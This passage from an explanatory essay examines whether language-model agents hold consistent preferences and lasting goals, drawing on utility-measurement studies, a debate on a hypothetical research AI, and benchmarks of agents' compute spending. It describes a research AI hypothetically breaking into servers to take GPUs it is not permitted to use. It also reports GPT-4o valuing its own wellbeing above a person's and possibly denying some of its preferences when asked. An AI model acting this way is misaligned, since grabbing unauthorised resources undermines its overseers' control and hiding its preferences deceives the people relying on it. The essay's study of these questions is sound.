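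Each of these budgets covered only two goods. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests that tests with more goods and budgets might find more inconsistency. It also describes a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to answer as, say, an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. A model's score may therefore depend on its instructions as well as on the model itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly finds that results across the field vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

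Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' values much more broadly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times with the descriptions in each order.

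A model's answers to the same question can vary, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each event *x* an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ². The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time. Larger models' answers fitted such utilities better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three events formed a circle. If a model chose its preference for each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of them would.

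One per cent is low, but 500 events form over 20 million sets of three, so about 200,000 of those sets would still be circles. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model could lose through each circle. Most of the grocery shoppers contradicted themselves too, but could have lost only a little by it. A model is much less exploitable if its circles involve events it values almost equally than if they include both a kayak and an asteroid strike.

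### From answers to exchange rates

To work out exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as lives saved in a particular country. They fitted each good's utilities with a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the quantity. Two quantities are worth the same when the curves give them equal utility, so *N* units of good 1 are worth *M* units of good 2 when

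*a*₁ ln *N* + *b*₁ = *a*₂ ln *M* + *b*₂.

If both curves have the same *a*, the rate *M*/*N* is the same for every quantity. Otherwise the rate changes with the quantity. For example, if the curves are ln *N* and ½ ln *M*, then *N* = 1 is worth *M* = 1, but *N* = 100 is worth *M* = 10,000.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated roughly ten American lives as worth one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives as worth one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

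These rates are not further evidence of consistency. Unlike Nadia's three rates, rates calculated from a single set of utilities fit together at any given level of utility, whatever the model's answers were. The evidence for consistency is how well the curves fit those answers. Mazeika and colleagues left out any good whose curve fitted poorly, so the published rates cover only the goods for which the model's answers were orderly.

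The questions also differ from a trade because the model compares two separate events, such as saving ten people in one country and saving one person in another. Ingrid's rate, by contrast, applied to changes in what she already had. The fitted curves don't show how a model that was already saving many people in both countries would move money between them.

### Does the wording matter?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to questions affected the answers of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling, phrasing and labels, and put the questions after long stretches of code. The average utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

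This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but exchange rates are more sensitive to small shifts in utility. The utilities run from about −3 to 3. Suppose saving ten times as many lives adds 1 to the utility. If a change of wording raised one country's curve by 0.3, the correlation would hardly change, but the value of a life there would double. Showing that the rates are stable would require recalculating them for each wording.

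The order of the options matters more. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever event was listed first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They find that averaging makes the utilities fit much better and argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference when they have to choose.

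They may be right, but a model in use is given its options in only one order. Someone who knew GPT-4o's habit could get it to switch through a series of nearly equal events and back to the first by always listing the next one as "A". If the model is indifferent, it loses nothing by switching, and a small fee for each switch should stop it. If it kept answering "A" despite the fee, it would be open to a money pump that doesn't show up in the averages. A fee would also help tell indifference from incomplete preferences, because a small fee needn't settle the choice when preferences are incomplete.

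One inconsistency remains after averaging. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and a constant discount factor fitted them badly. On a hyperbolic curve, a sum *X* due in *t* months is worth *X*/(1 + *kt*). If *k* is 0.1, $1,500 in a year is worth only $682, so the agent prefers $1,000 now. But $1,500 in six years is worth $183, while $1,000 in five years is worth $143, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. An agent that discounted this way at every date would reverse its plans as Paula and Marco did, but nobody asked GPT-4o again after the time had passed.

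### Answers that cost nothing

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predicted models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities did predict these answers, though loosely. The link was weaker in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which named its highest-utility option in 36.6 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained this model to give the preferences of a simulated panel of American citizens. Its agreement with the panel on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option fell to 30.0 per cent.

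They also found that, in larger models, a simple formula could predict the model's preferences from the internal activity that each event produced, almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They take this as evidence that the models represent utility. As with human brain scans, however, this doesn't show that the models use it to choose. A stronger test would change the activity directly, as Shizgal and Conover did with rats.

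All of these tests rely on what a model writes about imaginary choices. A model that assigns 60 of its 100 imaginary dollars to food in a budget experiment gives up nothing, and the next prompt gives it another 100. Rosa's extra $5, by contrast, came out of money she could have spent later. For people, small hypothetical and real gambles gave similar results in London, but those people had spent their lives paying for things. The tests don't show whether a model's stated rates predict how it would divide something it can run out of. Testing that requires a task in which what the model spends on one subgoal is no longer available for the others.

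## An AI agent on a long research project: does sharing compute require one lasting goal?

An AI agent that runs experiments has limited compute and time. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in research, one model decides which experiments to run and another writes and runs the code. They share 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours of elapsed time, so an hour spent checking one idea can't be spent on another. An agent on a project lasting months would face this tradeoff repeatedly, and it might seem to need a goal that stays the same throughout the project, or even outlasts it.

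Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, who work on AI safety, debate such an agent in *Context-dependent consequentialism*. Their example is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine-learning project using the methods a human would use. It has to choose an objective, break it into subgoals, test its ideas and revise its plans, and both agree that this takes some goal-directedness. MacDermott thinks it is enough for the AI to work capably towards goals while the context determines which goal, if any, it pursues. Gillen thinks context-dependent goals are unstable, and that an AI this capable will have long-term goals that stay the same across contexts.

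### The extra GPUs

Suppose the project needs more compute than the AI has, and there are GPUs on a server it has no permission to use. MacDermott imagines an AI that understands how it could break in but never considers it, because taking over servers is not among the methods it has learned for doing research. He suggests that how much an AI knows is separate from how much of that knowledge it uses in planning. The same system could choose chess moves by searching ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

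Gillen replies that an AI that learns to do research also learns the habits that would lead it to seek GPUs. Researchers constantly notice that something is missing, work out where to get it, try several ways and back up when one fails. An AI that produces new results must have learned to do this in thousands of situations, and a shortage of compute is one more such situation. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any genuinely novel six-month project that differ more from the AI's training than the search for GPUs does. If the AI can handle those parts, it should be able to handle the search.

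MacDermott doubts that the habit would carry over so cleanly. A language model may be able to say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. He thinks AI systems improve largely by memorising more useful habits, which together amount to competently pursuing a goal, so the strategies an AI considers may depend on accidents of its training. In one of his thought experiments, a model learns to say only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah", and otherwise acts as a researcher. He is more than 80 per cent confident that it would learn a simple switch instead of searching for ways to say "blah". Gillen comes to agree about the single word, but not about longer stretches of behaviour.

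In another, MacDermott imagines training a model to favour the research style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He expects the model to overlook some effective strategies without acquiring a second goal of resembling Schmidhuber. Gillen accepts that training can instil such habits, but he expects six months of hard research to wear them down. An AI that notices it never has ideas of a certain type will try to correct this, perhaps by asking other researchers how they come up with such ideas. A commenter suggests blocking only the higher levels of such reflection. Gillen replies that the block would have to last through months of work on a very hard problem, even while it was obstructing the solution.

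The GPU example tests the range of methods an AI considers more than how long its goals last. An AI could seize the GPUs for this project and lose interest in them when it ended, while another could keep one goal for years and never use the server, since Gillen allows that a rule against taking extra compute can be a stable part of what an AI aims at. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a related distinction between internal coherence, meaning that a system's parts work towards one end, and behavioural flexibility, meaning that the system can overcome obstacles. A system whose goals keep changing can still be very good at overcoming the obstacles to each one. Gillen's inference from research ability is therefore stronger for flexibility than for lasting goals. To reach lasting goals, he also needs the claim that the AI will examine its own goals and remove the differences between contexts.

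### Two projects and a hundred GPU-hours

Neither Gillen nor MacDermott appeals to wasted resources. The common-currency argument is a further consideration, and it could fail without settling their dispute.

Within a project, the objective determines how much a GPU-hour is worth. Suppose Nadia's laboratory gives an AI agent 100 GPU-hours to build a speech recogniser, and the agent can use them to clean the data or tune the model. It should value a GPU-hour the same for both tasks, as Robert did with money for his two wards. The agent needs this valuation only until the recogniser is finished, and it can use a different one for its next project.

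Now suppose the agent also has a vision project. Spending *x* hours on speech yields 6√*x* points, spending *y* hours on vision yields 8√*y* points, and Nadia values a point equally in both projects. These are the same formulas as for Robert's wards, so the best division is 36 hours for speech and 64 for vision. She could instead give each project a separate budget.

| Hours for speech | Hours for vision | Total points | Points from one more hour on speech | Points from one more hour on vision |
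|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 50 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 10 | 82 | 0.32 | 1.26 |

With separate budgets, the agent values an hour of compute separately within each project and never has to compare the two projects. Nadia loses 1 point this way if she splits the hours evenly, and 18 if she gives speech 90 of them. She doesn't need to set the budgets precisely, because any speech budget between 11 and 67 hours yields at least 95 points.

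A sensible budget can also go wrong later. Suppose the agent discovers on the first day that its approach to speech works poorly and will yield only √*x* points. The even split would then yield about 64 points, while moving almost all the hours to vision would yield 81. Someone has to be able to move the hours, and has to care about both projects to know when to move them, but that could be Nadia instead of the agent.

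Milder versions of this are probably common. According to *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains on real research tasks typically levelled off after about nine hours, and a disproportionate share of the later compute went on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. Those hours might have been more useful on another project. Under the scheme in *Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent that delegates work gives each worker a capped share of its own budget, and the caps can't add up to more than the total. These caps prevent workers from exceeding the budget, but they don't ensure that compute goes where it would help most.

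Even the loss of 18 points depends on adding the two projects' points together. An agent with no rate for trading one project's points against the other's wastes nothing by giving the speech project 90 hours, just as Robert's even split wasted nothing when he had no ratio for weighing children against old people.

The agent does waste compute if its ways of dividing it conflict, as Robert's did at his two hospitals. Suppose it has 100 hours every month, and returns start afresh each month. In January it gives speech 90 hours and vision 10, and in February it does the reverse. Over the two months speech earns 76 points and vision 101. If it had split the hours evenly each month, they would have earned 85 and 113. So the agent needs a fairly steady rate between two projects, but only while they share compute month after month, and many different rates would work.

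### A price that lasts for one task

*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) tested whether a single price helps a group of language-model agents share money. The agents solved coding problems in four phases: planning, dividing up the work, writing the code and refining it. A controlling model estimated how quickly each phase would benefit from spending, and an ordinary program then found the shadow price at which the four phases together used up the budget. For comparison, the controlling model also divided the money directly.

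With half the money they would spend without a limit, the agents kept 94.4 per cent of their unlimited score under the better of two versions of the pricing method, and 88.1 per cent when the model divided the money itself. The model gave refinement about half the money however hard the problem was, while the pricing method gave it 30 to 45 per cent on easy problems and 60 to 66 per cent on harder ones.

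An equal split scored five to six points out of 100 lower than the common price. But on a different task, in which agents answered questions in three phases, an equal split did just as well because the best division was nearly equal. As with Nadia's two budgets, the benefit of a common price depended on how far the fixed split was from the best one.

Finding the price also costs money. At the tighter budget, the controlling model's estimates made up about 29 per cent of all spending. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen deducted this cost from the budget for question answering, the advantage over the model's own division was no longer statistically significant.

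The program calculates a new price for each problem and doesn't reuse it. The agents doing the work don't need the price, since they are given only their own spending limits. The price is a common currency in step 4's sense, but it lasts for minutes and belongs to none of the agents that spend the money.

### Planning ahead with stored values

Wentworth and Lorell, who proposed the contracts for completing an agent's preferences, pointed out in 2025 that a subgoal comes with unstated limits. Someone getting cocoa powder to bake a cake shouldn't break the eggs on the way. Similarly, if Nadia's agent speeds up its training code as one step in the speech project, it shouldn't fill the shared disk or delete the test data, because later steps need the space and the data. If fast code were its only goal, it would have no reason to avoid either.

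These limits protect only what the rest of the plan needs. They keep the agent from using all its GPU-hours on one subgoal, but they don't give it a reason to leave another laboratory's GPUs alone. They also don't give it a reason to leave the disk tidy for the next project, unless it cares about that project too.

An agent can't rework its whole plan at every step, so it may store an estimate of what each position is worth. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth explains how such estimates can add up to planning over a long period. If *V*(*s*, *t*) is the value of being in position *s* at time *t*, the estimates are consistent when

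*V*(*s*, *t*) = max *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1),

where the maximum is over the positions *s*′ that the agent can reach in one step. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation. At the end, a position's value is whatever the agent ultimately wants it to be. If the equation holds everywhere, an agent that always moves to the highest-valued next position gets the best final result it could have reached.

Suppose Nadia's agent can either tune its model, which it values at 70, or enlarge its dataset, which it values at 60. It chooses to tune. But the best position it can reach after tuning is worth only 50, so 70 was too high, and the agent would have done better to enlarge the dataset. It can detect the mistake by comparing the 70 with the values one step later, without looking at the rest of the project.

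The equation is the same whatever the agent wants, because the agent's goals enter it only through the values assigned to the last positions. Local checks can therefore produce behaviour that serves one distant objective, much as local prices did on the internet. How far ahead that objective lies depends on where the stored values stop. If the last positions are finished speech recognisers and leftover compute has no value, the agent will plan only to the end of the speech project. If leftover GPU-hours have value because another project can use them, the price of compute carries over to that project.

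Wentworth's argument covers only objectives about the final result. He notes that any stored values fit some objective if the agent may also care about what happens at each step. One commenter gives the example of someone who wants to get out of debt but also wants to act with honour along the way. Wentworth also leaves out chance and approximation, but he expects that very inconsistent values would not come close to maximising any objective about the final result.

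### Does waste push agents towards one goal?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that sharing compute requires one lasting goal to some extent. She is answering Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour, even twitching on the ground, maximises some utility function. Grace replies that an agent whose behaviour fits a utility function may still have internal preferences that conflict, and that this gives someone a reason to resolve the conflict. The agent or its designers may reform its preferences, or more consistent agents may outcompete it.

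She expects a reformed agent to resemble the original. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring some peculiar sequence of trades. The reformed agent will also pursue its goals more forcefully, because it works against itself less. Her example of an agent that works against itself is a company that cycles through three chief executives, each of whom undoes the others' policies. Nadia's agent did something similar when it swapped its budgets between January and February, and it lost about a tenth of its points on each project.

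Grace says we don't know how strong this force is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and an incentive for something doesn't mean it will happen. The force should be weakest where budgets are already roughly right. Nadia would gain only one point by replacing her even split with the best one, and that might not be worth the effort of finding the best split.

The waste also doesn't show which objective the agent should adopt. The agent would be efficient whether it gave speech 20 hours every month or 80. But the implied value of a point on speech, measured in points on vision, is four times as high at 80 hours as at 20.

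For agents like MacDermott's, whose goals depend on the context, the pressure may come entirely from outside. Grace agrees that an agent that always values red balls more highly on Tuesdays is consistent and has no obvious reason to change itself. Its owner might have a reason to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. In Nadia's case, this pushes the agent towards her rate between speech and vision, which she may change next month. An agent with a lasting rate of its own would then waste compute by her standards, so she has a reason to prefer one that takes its rate from her.

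### How agents spend compute at present

If designers and competition had already removed most of this waste, today's agents should use their compute well. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) found that they often don't. In its tests, agents received research questions and a machine with simulated GPUs, usually four, which replayed recorded experiments at their original speed. In one task, the agent had to decide which of nine optimisers (methods of adjusting a model during training) met a stated rule. Eight can be ruled out from their first half-hour of training, so a careful engineer would need 4 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 19 hours because it trained all nine to the end. It got the right answer and kept its GPUs busy 93 per cent of the time.

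Across eight models, 52 per cent of GPU time went to work needed for the answer and 22 per cent to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the rest. Asking the agents to finish faster did not solve the problem. It helped much more to have the agents first write a plan stating which early results would make other runs unnecessary, and to let a program stop those runs. This removed over 80 per cent of the extra time.

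The Opus run used about $2 worth of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and about $520 worth of GPU time, at nearly $7 per GPU-hour. With the planning method, a run on four of the five models tested cost less than $15 in tokens and freed up to 57 GPU-hours. At best, an agent could save GPU time for about 26 cents an hour. An agent that doesn't do so acts as if a GPU-hour were worth less than 26 cents, though it may not have thought of stopping early.

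People can supply the missing rate from outside. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a four-day research campaign by AI agents, prices GPU time at the median rent of $3.49 an hour to compare it with the cost of running the agents. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which the agents' own computation was 9 per cent. The rental market sets this rate for every project, although no agent has a goal that covers them all.

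Pakhomov and colleagues chose their nine tasks from 28 designs partly because agents persistently wasted time on them, so their figures don't estimate waste in research generally. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems with one shared budget and one point for each correct answer, so the models had a single scale of value from the start. In 71 of 72 comparisons, the best division of the budget would have earned more points than the model did. Wang and colleagues calculated the best division from the same model's attempts at each problem alone, so it relies on hindsight that the model didn't have.

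The models also tended to spend their budget on problems in the order they came. When the budget was tight and they had no tools, the first of the six problems took between 21 and 53 per cent of the output that could be traced to a problem. Wang and colleagues tested three models with tools, requiring each to look at every problem before returning to any. This rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's coding score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six without using any price, but it lowered another model's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48.

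These models had one objective and one budget and still divided the budget badly, so an agent that wastes compute may have a definite goal. Dividing it well wouldn't have shown that they had a lasting goal, because the budget and the points ended with the sixth problem.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes the closest case to Gillen and MacDermott's project. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, one agent ran roughly a hundred experiments to design a network for recognising images. It chose each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People wrote the research question, set the budget and decided when each phase ended. The agent mostly took small, safe steps. Safdar and Saadeldin blame this chiefly on a rule they had given it, which was to keep a change if it beat the best design so far and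 otherwise undo it.

Much of the project's continuity came from outside the model, from the brief and a log of past experiments that the agent had to read at the start of each session. When people rewrote the brief to demand bolder ideas and listed five examples, the agent later tried versions of all five. This fits MacDermott's picture of a system that carries out research projects and takes its objective from the context. Gillen could fairly answer that this was a single run, that the design fell short of the best existing ones on the largest test, and that his claim is about an AI that can overcome obstacles nobody has overcome before.

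No second project competed for this agent's GPUs. In a more direct test, one agent would divide a budget between two projects for several months, and its owner would change what each project is worth halfway through. If the agent kept trading the projects off at the old rate despite the new instructions, that would be some evidence of the kind of goal Gillen expects.
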